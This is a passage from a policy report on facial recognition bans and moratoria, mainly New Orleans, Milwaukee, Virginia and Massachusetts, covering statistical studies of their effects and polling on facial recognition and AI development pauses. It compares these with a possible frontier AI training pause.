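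The police also used a second system, which they did not report to the council. Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, runs a network of cameras on homes, businesses and city property. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, controls it. More than 200 of the cameras could recognize faces, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial*. Lagarde's staff put wanted people on a watch list, and when a camera found a likely match, an app alerted officers on their phones. The ordinance did not permit this kind of live facial recognition.

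The alerts began by early 2023 and continued in secret for about two years. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that the alerts played a part in dozens of arrests and that the police did not tell the people they arrested about the alerts. The council could not have stopped this by controlling purchases, because Project NOLA had no contract with the police and officers just downloaded the app.

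Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, while the *Washington Post* was investigating them. She promised to bring the department "within the boundaries of the ordinance". But Lagarde kept sending alerts to the state police and federal agencies, which a city ordinance does not bind.

The strongest evidence for the system came a few weeks later, when ten inmates escaped from the New Orleans jail. The state police sent Lagarde their details, and within ten minutes the cameras had found two of them in the French Quarter. Police arrested one. Kirkpatrick called this "the exact reason why facial recognition technology is so critical" and said she wanted the city to run its own live system. A critic could accept this use and still object to the other alerts. The EU's rules, for instance, allow police to look for particular dangerous people with a judge's approval,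 but that would not cover two years of alerts about anyone a private citizen had put on a list.

The pause seems to have been incomplete. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained thousands of pages of police records, including emails from November 2025 in which officers sent Lagarde photographs of people they wanted him to find. One officer wanted footage from before a robbery that showed the suspect wearing a particular bag. In another email, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated" the detective's account.

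The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints against the officers on the grounds that sending a request was not a "use" of facial recognition. On that reading, an officer could ask someone else to run any number of searches without violating a ban on use. The Boston and Maine laws leave less room for this argument because both forbid officials to obtain the results, and Maine's also forbids them to request a search.

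Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned against the program, but the emails are direct evidence of what officers did in November. The evidence for the months since is much weaker. Stanley infers that the requests have continued because he has seen no sign that they stopped, and Wollenweber has received no later records. The council decided against a law that would have endorsed Project NOLA, so the 2022 ordinance still applies.

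### Bans that ended and bans that lasted

Virginia's ban lasted one year. From July 1, 2021, local police could not buy or use facial recognition unless the legislature authorized it. On July 1, 2022, a new law let them use it for a list of purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a dead person. The software must score at least 98% accuracy in federal tests. Police may not use it to track people in public in real time or cite a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause.

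In May 2022 Reuters attributed the retreat from bans in Virginia and elsewhere to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers. Both explanations fit the timing, since homicides in Virginia had risen in 2020 and again in 2021, and police groups and the security industry's trade association supported the new law. But nobody has shown how the legislature would have voted without one or the other. The ban was also easy to replace because it was in effect a moratorium that would end when legislators agreed on rules, which they did quickly.

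Other restrictions have expired or narrowed. California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras ended on January 1, 2023, after a bill to make it permanent failed. In 2021, Vermont's legislature exempted investigations of child sexual exploitation from its moratorium.

Rising crime can't be the whole explanation, because some cities kept their bans despite it. Portland, Oregon, had record numbers of homicides in 2021 and 2022, and Austin had a record in 2021, but neither repealed its restrictions. San Francisco also kept its ban when a 2024 vote loosened the city's other surveillance rules.

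Bans may be more likely to last where police were not already using facial recognition. Boston's police were not using it when the council banned it, so no detective could point to a case that the ban had spoiled. New Orleans detectives and several Virginia forces had used the software before their bans and could ask for it back. Exceptions probably help bans last too. Maine's law, in place since 2021, lets police request a search when they are investigating a serious crime. A ban that police can get around through a neighboring force may also survive partly because it hardly restricts them, though its supporters would not want it to last for that reason. These explanations are guesses because there are so few cases.

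### Local refusals in 2025 and 2026

Milwaukee's police stopped using facial recognition in February 2026, without a vote. More than 60 residents came to a hearing of the city's Fire and Police Commission, where the department admitted it was still running searches while it drafted a policy for them. The next day Chief Jeffrey Norman banned the technology for the whole department until the policy was finished, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*. His chief of staff said the department still thought the technology was useful but that "public trust is far more valuable".

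Norman also ended talks with Biometrica, a company that had offered the software in exchange for 2.5 million jail and booking photographs. As with the app in New Orleans, the deal would have involved no purchase.

Residents had trouble finding out how the police had used facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union of Wisconsin requested records, waited five months, and then learned that the department did not track requests in individual investigations. It then asked about 16 cases that the police had presented as successes, and in a handful of them the police reports did not mention facial recognition. The department's log of searches goes back only to 2024.

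Milwaukee's police chief declared the city's ban as a moratorium and can end it alone. The commission could not have imposed one because the state legislature removed its power to set police policy. The police officers' association objected that the decision shifted risk onto residents and officers, and pointed out that a match only gives detectives a lead.

A larger wave of refusals concerns automated license plate readers, cameras that photograph passing cars and record each plate with the time and place. They do not identify faces, and even an accurate plate reading does not establish who was driving. But a city that keeps the records can reconstruct much of a person's movements, and critics raise many of the same objections as they do to facial recognition. The best-known seller is Flock Safety. By July 2026, dozens of cities were trying to get rid of its cameras, according to Techdirt.

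Austin brought plate readers back in March 2024 for a one-year trial, which could continue only after a city audit. The police had to delete the data within a week. The program scanned 75 million plates, according to Community Impact's *75M license plates scanned under rebooted Austin police program* (2025), and the city then ended it over privacy concerns. The default mattered because supporters needed the council to act to keep the program, while in most cities opponents have to persuade a council to cancel one. City staff later withdrew a $2 million plan for AI cameras in parks shortly before a vote, even though the seller said the cameras did not use facial recognition, according to Austin Monitor's *Austin drops AI surveillance cameras from consideration as residents raise privacy concerns*.

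San Diego reversed its decision faster. In mid-2026, a majority of its council voted to keep Flock's plate readers, but five months later, on November 16, the council voted 7 to 0 to suspend them, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). The plate readers share a contract of nearly $12 million with the city's "smart streetlight" cameras, and the two cannot be separated. The council therefore also rejected the policy for using the streetlights, by 5 votes to 2, according to Balc's *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (2026). The votes made it possible to end the contract but did not end it.

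Mayor Todd Gloria could veto the measure, Bowen noted before the vote in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026). An override needs six of the council's nine members, so the seven who voted to suspend the plate readers could overrule him if they voted together again. A decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, and public opposition ended that program too, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026).

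Much of the recent opposition comes from fear of the federal government. In Milwaukee, many speakers described how immigration agents might use local data. In July 2025, it emerged that police in San Francisco and Oakland had shared license plate records with federal agencies, apparently violating a California law that limits help with immigration enforcement. Better software would not resolve this objection, though a change of federal administration might weaken it. San Francisco has kept its plate readers under tighter rules, according to KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions*, but its contract is up for renewal in February 2027.

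### The company moratoria of June 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced within four days of each other that they would limit their sales of facial recognition, though no law required them to. These announcements are the closest precedent for a voluntary pause by AI laboratories.

| Company | What it stopped | What it could still do | When the limit would end |
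|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Selling general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Build systems for particular customers | No end date |
| Amazon | Police use of its Rekognition software to compare faces in criminal investigations | Help find missing people; sell to other customers | After one year; in 2021 Amazon extended it "until further notice" |
| Microsoft | Selling facial recognition to US police departments | Sell to other customers | When Congress passes a national law grounded in human rights |

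Amazon and Microsoft appear to have kept their promises as worded. Amazon could have resumed sales to police in June 2021 but chose not to. Microsoft's moratorium has lasted more than six years because Congress has not passed the law the company asked for. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. But outsiders cannot inspect either company's customer list, so the evidence is mainly the lack of known violations.

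IBM's record is less clear. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that the company had signed a contract worth about $70 million to work on the British government's biometrics system, which would include face matching for police. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose software and the contract was consistent with its promise. The contract may have been consistent, but people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving the facial recognition business would not have expected it.

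A similar question arose over Amazon in 2024, when the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find things like weapons in images. As in the previous case, the company itself decided what its promise meant. Amazon said the FBI's use did not break its moratorium, which covers only the comparison of faces.

The moratoria did not stop American police from using facial recognition, because other companies kept selling it. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that police had run nearly a million searches on its system. None of the three companies had been a leading supplier to the police, and Microsoft said in 2020 that it was not selling them the technology. Their withdrawal probably helped the campaign against facial recognition more than it reduced police searches.

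In 2019 Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice not to put face matching on its cameras for the time being. The company remained free to decide when to add it. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

An AI laboratory that stopped training would risk falling behind in its main business, a far greater sacrifice than Amazon made in giving up a handful of police customers. The facial recognition promises held, but they required so little sacrifice that they are weak evidence that a laboratory would keep a promise to pause. The three companies also stopped only sales for certain uses and could keep improving their software, which a laboratory could not do to the same extent under a training pause.

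The wording of Microsoft's promise is still a useful model in one respect, because outsiders can partly check whether its condition has been met. Anyone can see whether Congress has passed a law, although someone would have to judge whether the law was grounded in human rights. The halt to training that OpenAI announced in September 2026 had no condition that outsiders could check.

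## Statistical studies of what facial recognition and its bans change

Case reports can show that officers broke a ban, but not whether the ban led to more crime or fewer arrests. To find out, researchers have compared cities that use or ban facial recognition with cities that do not. Their results conflict, and most of the studies of bans are student theses and conference papers.

### Comparing changes in two cities

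Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the invented city of Easton bans police facial recognition at the end of 2020, and nearby Weston does not.

| City | Robberies in 2020 | Robberies in 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easton (ban) | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| Weston (no ban) | 1,000 | 1,060 | +60 |

Robberies rose by 100 in Easton, but judging from Weston's figures, 60 of those would have happened anyway. The estimated effect of the ban is therefore 40 extra robberies.

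This calculation relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that robberies would have risen equally in both cities without the ban. Researchers can check whether the two cities moved together in earlier years, but nobody can observe how many robberies Easton would have had in 2021 without its ban. If Easton also lost a tenth of its police officers that year, the calculation would count the effects of that loss as effects of the ban. Using many cities helps only if such events are no more common in cities that pass bans than in those that don't.

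Comparing a city with others, even doubtful matches, is better than looking at it alone. London's police commissioner partly credited live facial recognition for the city's murder rate falling to its lowest on record in 2025, when there were 97 murders, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But homicides also fell by 21% that year in a sample of 40 large American cities, where police hardly use live facial recognition, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Homicide Falls Sharply in Major U.S. Cities Amid Continuing Decline* (2026). London's murders might therefore have fallen without the cameras.

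### Cities that adopted facial recognition

The strongest evidence that the technology reduces crime comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), a study led by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson. It covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and uses differences in when police departments adopted the software to estimate its effects. Felony violence and homicide fell in cities that adopted it, relative to other cities, and racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses did not grow. The reductions were larger in cities that adopted it earlier. Tests of the parallel trends assumption supported the result.

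According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), only 54 of the 268 cities used facial recognition by 2020. Those cities may also have bought other equipment around the same time. In an opinion article, Johnson and Johnson themselves note that New York and Los Angeles combine facial recognition with street cameras and license plate readers. If a city installs all three within a year or two, researchers can't use crime statistics to separate their effects, even if the city's earlier crime trend matched that of the other cities.

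Another possible error could instead make the study understate the benefit. When cities adopt a technology in different years, simple versions of the method use early adopters as part of the comparison group for later ones. If the benefits grow over time, as Johnson's team found, crime in the early adopters is still falling, so the later adopters look less successful than they were.

*A Quantitative Analysis on Impact of Facial Recognition Technology on Chicago Crime* (Gao, 2021), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Chicago, found much less. It compares Chicago, whose police began using facial recognition software from DataWorks Plus in 2013, with Milwaukee. Of eight types of crime, including homicide, assault and robbery, only motor vehicle theft changed significantly, falling by an average of 30% relative to Milwaukee. Gao also forecast Chicago's crime from the city's own crime history,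 and motor vehicle theft was below the forecast.

Because the study compares only two cities, a local event in either could explain the result. Gao searched council records and news reports and found no likely candidate, but a police operation against car thieves might not appear in either source. Gao also cites a magazine investigation that found Chicago police had misclassified or downgraded serious crimes. Gao recommends limiting facial recognition to nonviolent crimes, where it seemed to help. Most laws do the reverse, as in Maine, which allows searches only for serious crimes because a stolen car seems a weaker reason than a murder to search millions of faces.

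The evidence on race is also mixed. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that facial recognition was associated with more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people. This finding does not directly contradict the later study, also led by Thaddeus Johnson, which looked only at arrests for violent offenses. The 2022 study also has a weaker design, because comparing cities within a single year can't establish whether the software widened the gap or departments with wide gaps were more likely to buy it.

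*AI Adoption in U.S. Police Departments* (Han and Oh, 2025), a conference paper on 3,270 departments, found that surveillance technology increased racial disparities by 7.6% in departments where more than 83% of officers were white, but had no such effect in more diverse ones. If that is right, the effect depends partly on who uses the technology. But the paper groups facial recognition with license plate readers, so the plate readers might account for some or all of the increase.

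### Cities that banned it

Banning facial recognition does not simply reverse its adoption, because detectives keep their cameras and other tools, and the software they lose is far more accurate than most of what police used between 1997 and 2020. Studies of bans are therefore more relevant than studies of adoption to a council considering a ban, but few exist. One is *Facing Facts* (Latkowski, 2024), a Georgetown University thesis on bans and policing. Another, *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), is an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia that compares eight Massachusetts cities that passed bans with other cities and towns in the state from 2017 to 2023.

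Taliaferro found no clear effect on most crimes. Vandalism and other property damage rose by an estimated 4.2 incidents per 100,000 people a month after a ban, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 9.2. This was the only one of twelve results to pass even a loose significance test, with a 10% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. If bans had no effect on anything, twelve such independent tests would still produce at least one false positive about 72% of the time.

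A second method, designed for cities that act at different times, gave different results. The change in property damage was no longer statistically significant. Robbery fell after bans when Taliaferro used monthly data, and simple assault rose when he used yearly data.

Taliaferro concludes that police should stop using facial recognition until there is better evidence for it. He argues that if it reduced crime, the bans would have produced a visible change, but his estimates are too imprecise to support that argument. For aggravated assault, the confidence interval runs from 5.1 fewer incidents per 100,000 people a month to 3.0 more. The places he studied averaged 15.8, so the bans could have cut these assaults by about a third, raised them by nearly a fifth, or had any effect in between. He did not test homicide, so his results can't confirm or refute what Johnson's team found.

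Taliaferro also had trouble establishing what each ban changed. Boston had said it did not use facial recognition, but he cites records obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union in which the city's detectives asked the state's driver's license agency for searches. The same records contain no requests from four of the eight cities, including Worcester and Springfield. If police in those cities never used the software, banning it could not have affected crime there, and including those cities makes any effect elsewhere harder to detect.

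The thesis dates Springfield's ban to February 2021 in one list and February 2020 in another. An error of a year matters a great deal where the thesis compares crime just before and just after each ban.

The conference paper *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement* (Kim and Joo, 2025) found that clearance rates fell significantly after full bans, by similar amounts across races and genders. The clearance rate is roughly the share of reported crimes for which police arrest and charge someone. The drop is the best statistical evidence that bans have a downside, and facial recognition should affect clearance rates directly. A detective can use a match to identify a suspect even if no criminal has heard of the software, whereas it can deter only people who know about it.

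Kim and Joo think the uniform effect challenges assumptions about biased technology. But clearance rates don't separate right arrests from wrong ones, because a case can count as cleared when police charge an innocent person after a false match. Software could help solve crimes equally well in every group and still produce more false matches for Black people.

### Other changes between 2019 and 2021

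American cities passed most of their bans within three years. About 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020 and five more followed in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. The years when these bans passed also included the pandemic, the protests over George Floyd's murder and a national surge in homicide. In the Council on Criminal Justice's sample, homicides peaked in 2021 and had fallen by 44% by 2025. A study that only compared a city before and after a 2020 ban could therefore make the ban appear to raise or lower murders, depending on how many years the study covered.

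A comparison group solves this problem only if the pandemic and protests affected its cities similarly. Taliaferro's comparison group includes Aquinnah, a town of a few hundred people on Martha's Vineyard. Office workers staying home in 2020 emptied downtown Boston, but could not have had the same effect on Aquinnah.

Police staffing is an even harder problem for Kim and Joo's result, because fewer detectives would solve fewer crimes with or without facial recognition. LELDF's *More Policing, Less Murder* (2025), from a group that defends police officers, attributes falling clearance rates to officers who quit and to those who stayed but made fewer stops and arrests. The group has an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible, and staff losses were probably worse in some cities that passed bans. Minneapolis, for example, banned facial recognition in February 2021, while its police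 department was losing hundreds of officers after Floyd's murder.

Crime can also affect bans, as it did in New Orleans. Police there called for repeal after homicide reports had risen 67% over two years, according to Carrier Management (2022). If a city repeals a ban when murders are unusually high, they are likely to fall afterwards, as they did nationally. A careless researcher would credit facial recognition with the whole decline.

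### Whether the effects are plausible

Facial recognition cannot directly solve many crimes where police rarely use it. After a legal settlement tightened the rules, Detroit's police used it 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 uses in 2023. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reported that only three of the nine searches in 2025 concerned murders. Detroit had 203 homicides in 2024, so even if all three searches had solved a case, they could have raised the share of murders solved by only one or two percentage points.

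Homicides in Detroit fell from 252 in 2023 to 203 in 2024, while the police used facial recognition software less. Homicides were also falling across the country, so this does not show that using the software less reduced them, but it makes it less likely that the software had been preventing many homicides in Detroit.

The same arithmetic applies to clearance rates. If a city has 10,000 reported crimes a year and solves 2,000, its clearance rate is 20%. A ban that prevented 100 successful searches, each in a case that police could not otherwise have solved, would reduce the rate to 19%. New Orleans completed 15 searches in about a year, far fewer than 100.

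An effect is more believable in New York or Los Angeles, where police ran thousands of searches a year. A single arrest may also prevent several crimes if the person is a repeat offender. But neither New York nor Los Angeles has a ban, so studies of bans have to rely mostly on places where police used facial recognition less to begin with.

### What crime figures leave out

Even if a study finds that a ban had no effect on crime, the ban may still have prevented the harms its supporters cared about. The most concrete of these harms is wrongful arrest, which researchers cannot yet count reliably. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports at least nine American cases as of March 2026. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* counts at least 14, and Biometric Update's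 *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes a fifteenth.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether wrongful arrests involving facial recognition were becoming more common and labeled the trend "unclassifiable". Nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police, so even an accurate number of these arrests would not yield an error rate.

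Taliaferro roughly compares the costs and benefits of facial recognition. He values the property damage it might prevent at about $122,000 a year, and sets this against the $300,000 that Detroit paid a man after a wrongful arrest. But his savings are per 100,000 residents, while the settlement was for a whole city. In a city of 650,000, his method would give savings of nearly $800,000 a year. The estimated reduction in property damage may also be due to chance.

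The effect on protest is even harder to measure. Taliaferro cites a 2021 paper by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that facial recognition helped local governments in China suppress political unrest. Police there might count a canceled march as a success, while crime statistics in an American city would not record it. Those statistics also don't measure the anonymity people lose when they visit a clinic or a mosque knowing that a camera could identify them. A council can reasonably ban the technology for these reasons even if it helps solve crimes, but it should then admit that some crimes may go unsolved.

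### Why there is no such study of a frontier pause

The closest thing to data on a national halt comes from Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They found that the Italians' output, measured by software releases, fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass internet blocks.

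A year later the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group and counts many more kinds of work. It found that less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, perhaps because they stopped wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, but their overall output did not change. The main finding from the economists' study of the same ban had changed from a large loss to a gain for some people. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italy with France and Portugal, and uses the lifting of the ban as a second test.

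Italy's ban applied only to use, so OpenAI could keep training models in the United States. A training pause would be much harder to study because only a few companies train frontier models and they react to one another. Anthropic's delay to pre-training will let researchers compare its next models with its rivals'. But if the rivals speed up to take advantage of the delay, or slow down because they face less competition, their models won't show what would have happened without it. A worldwide pause would leave no comparison group.

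A pause in one country would produce more data. Researchers could track how much compute its companies used, how many AI researchers moved abroad and whether foreign models caught up. They could also compare the length of tasks that new models complete with the trend METR measured earlier. They would need records from before the pause, especially of how companies divide compute between training and research, which companies mostly keep secret.

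None of this would measure the main benefit that supporters expect from a pause, which is a lower risk of catastrophe. If a pause cut that risk from 1% a year to 0.5%, the chance of getting through ten years safely would rise from about 90% to 95%. Ten safe years would therefore be almost no evidence that the pause had worked.

Smaller incidents happen more often, so researchers could count those instead, but they would have to adjust for how much people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars. Reported crashes in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the cars drove about 3.3 times as far, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. During a training pause, people would probably use existing models more, so incidents could increase even as each use became safer. A lower incident rate would be good evidence that existing models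 had become safer to use, but much weaker evidence about the more capable models companies would train after the pause.

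## Opinion surveys on facial recognition limits and AI pauses

Pollsters can ask people how much safety they would give up for anonymity, which nobody can calculate from crime statistics. In most surveys, a majority of Americans accepts police use of facial recognition, and a majority also wants AI development to slow down or pause. Yet about twenty American cities have banned police use of facial recognition, and no government has imposed a slowdown on AI development. Both survey results depend a good deal on how pollsters word the question.

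### Facial recognition

In June 2019, a month after San Francisco's board first voted for its ban, the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults about facial recognition. Security Today's *Survey* (2019) reported that 56% trusted the police to use the technology responsibly and 59% considered police use acceptable. Only 30% accepted employers using it to record attendance, and 15% accepted advertisers using it to see how people respond to public displays.

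Pew Research Center asked a different question in November 2021 for *AI and Human Enhancement*. It found that 46% thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and 27% were unsure. The drop from 59% to 46% doesn't show that support fell, because the later question asked about widespread use and let people answer that they were unsure.

Neither survey included a question about a ban. In 2019, two groups with a stake in the issue polled people about limits and got very different results. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which was campaigning for a statewide moratorium on government use, reported that 79% of the state's voters supported one. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank partly funded by technology companies, reported that only 26% of Americans wanted the government to strictly limit the technology.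 Support fell to 18% when the question included the condition that limits would come at the expense of public safety.

British surveys also show more support for facial recognition when the police use it than when others do. *Beyond face value* (2019), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, reports a YouGov survey of about 4,100 people that the institute paid for. Around 70% supported police use in criminal investigations, but 55% wanted the government to restrict it. About three quarters were uncomfortable with shops using the technology to track customers or employers using it in hiring. Majorities also opposed its use in schools (67%) and on public transport (61%), according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*. The institute's director responded by calling for a voluntary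 moratorium by everyone who sold or used the technology. That went further than the answers about police use, which favored rules.

The most detailed recent survey is *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), which the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing, commissioned in January 2025. In a random sample of 3,920 people in England and Wales, 64% supported "the use of facial recognition technology in policing" and 11% opposed it.

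As many as 97% thought it at least sometimes acceptable for police to compare a crime scene photograph with their database, but only 36% thought it always acceptable. The 97% is a weaker endorsement than it looks, because someone who wanted a law as strict as Maine's would also have answered "sometimes".

The survey also shows how wording can affect answers. When people read about a police van scanning passersby for suspects, 8% said this was never acceptable. The researchers then showed those 306 people a list of offenses. More than half would accept live facial recognition to catch a murderer, and only 30% still rejected it for every offense. An opponent of the technology could fairly object that the list didn't mention that the cameras also scan everyone else on the street.

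Support for police use of facial recognition depended heavily on trust in the police. It was 81% among people who trusted them completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Acceptance of live facial recognition also varied by place, from 81% at airports and 64% at protests to 38% at schools and 37% on residential streets. About a fifth expected to avoid an area where police were using it, or to consider avoiding it or spending less time there, and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to answer this way. These answers are predictions, not observed behavior, but they give some idea of an effect on public life that crime figures don't measure.

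The concerns people chose from a list fit the objection to surveillance better than the objection to inaccuracy. Of them, 68% worried about misuse or hacking, and 46% disliked having no control over the data police collect. Almost half worried about false identification, but only 20% chose bias and 19% chose unreliable software.

Pollsters rarely ask about emotion recognition. In a Pew survey from December 2022, 70% of Americans opposed employers using facial recognition to analyze workers' expressions, far more than opposed using it to record attendance. On this question, the majority view is consistent with the EU's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

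### Slowing or pausing AI

The 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute prompted the first polls on a pause. That April, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", in a question that mentioned the technology leaders who had signed the letter. Of those polled, 69% were in favor and 13% were against. When YouGov described the proposal in several other ways, support was between 58% and 61%. The same month, Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, used what it considered more neutral wording and estimated 51% support and 25% opposition.

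The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, also tried two wordings in 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that support for slowing AI down was 72% with both, but the share who wanted to speed it up rose from 8% to 15% when the question gave more detail. The added detail seems to have led some undecided people to oppose a slowdown.

Campaigners most often cite the Future of Life Institute's poll *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which the institute funded and published in the same week as its statement on superintelligence. The poll found that 64% of Americans supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In a separate result, 64% also opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor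 call for superintelligence ban*, the 64% opposed included 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it (a ban, in this report's terms) and 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable (a moratorium).

In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The figure was 64% in late September, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* for the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Among Democrats it was 76%, and among Republicans 54%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also in September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

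Also in September, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. More than two-thirds agreed with it, Common Dreams reported. Because the bill combines a ban with a moratorium, the result doesn't show how many people would support either on its own. In October, a poll by Bryson Gillette, the firm that conducted the Future of Life Institute's survey, found that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

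The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. It found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral.

| Pollster and date | Who answered | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, November 2021 | US adults | Would widespread police use of facial recognition be good or bad for society? | 46% good, 27% bad, 27% unsure |
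| Home Office, January 2025 | 3,920 people aged 16 and over, England and Wales | Do you support or oppose police use of facial recognition? | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Do you support a six-month pause on some AI development? | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | US adults | The same pause, in more neutral words | 51% support, 25% oppose |
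| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Do you support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% support |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% unsure |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
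| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 US adults | Do you support or oppose new data centers in your area? | 49% oppose, 21% support, 30% neutral |

### Why the percentages can't simply be compared

People tend to agree with proposals that sound careful, even if the proposals conflict. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, although development cannot be slow and paused at the same time. Some of them may have meant that either would be better than the current situation. The same problem affects an Ipsos survey from March 2026, quoted in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

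The pollsters' own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), contains stronger evidence that many people do not hold their answers firmly. The firm tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do. Among the 15% with the lowest scores, the two most popular policies were heavy regulation and an immediate pause, but 39% also supported unrestricted development. The highest scorers worried more about the risks. Of this group, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. This counts against the idea that the public fears AI only because it does not understand it.

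Few respondents are likely to have thought about training runs before the poll, and 44% in the same survey had used AI tools minimally or never. Bryson Gillette therefore gave them a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" and warned that the technology might follow human-level AI within weeks. Their answers were partly a reaction to that description. None of these polls asked about a limit on compute, so they can't be used to choose between, say, a treaty that stops training at 10²⁴ operations and Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait.

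The answer options a poll offers also affect its results. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed a local AI data center, compared with 49% in Annenberg's poll. If Annenberg's neutral respondents are excluded, opposition there is also 70% (49 of the remaining 70 points). The two polls may have measured much the same opinion and differed because only Annenberg offered a middle option. Similarly, Pew recorded 16% as unsure about the pace of AI, while AP-NORC's three answers account for almost everyone. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in both polls, so unsure people probably chose one of AP-NORC's other two answers, although the polls were seven months apart.

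Mentioning a trade-off reduces support for restrictions in some cases, as with facial recognition and public safety. In August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted strict AI regulation because of the risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, which did not offer this choice between regulation and innovation, only 12% opposed strong rules.

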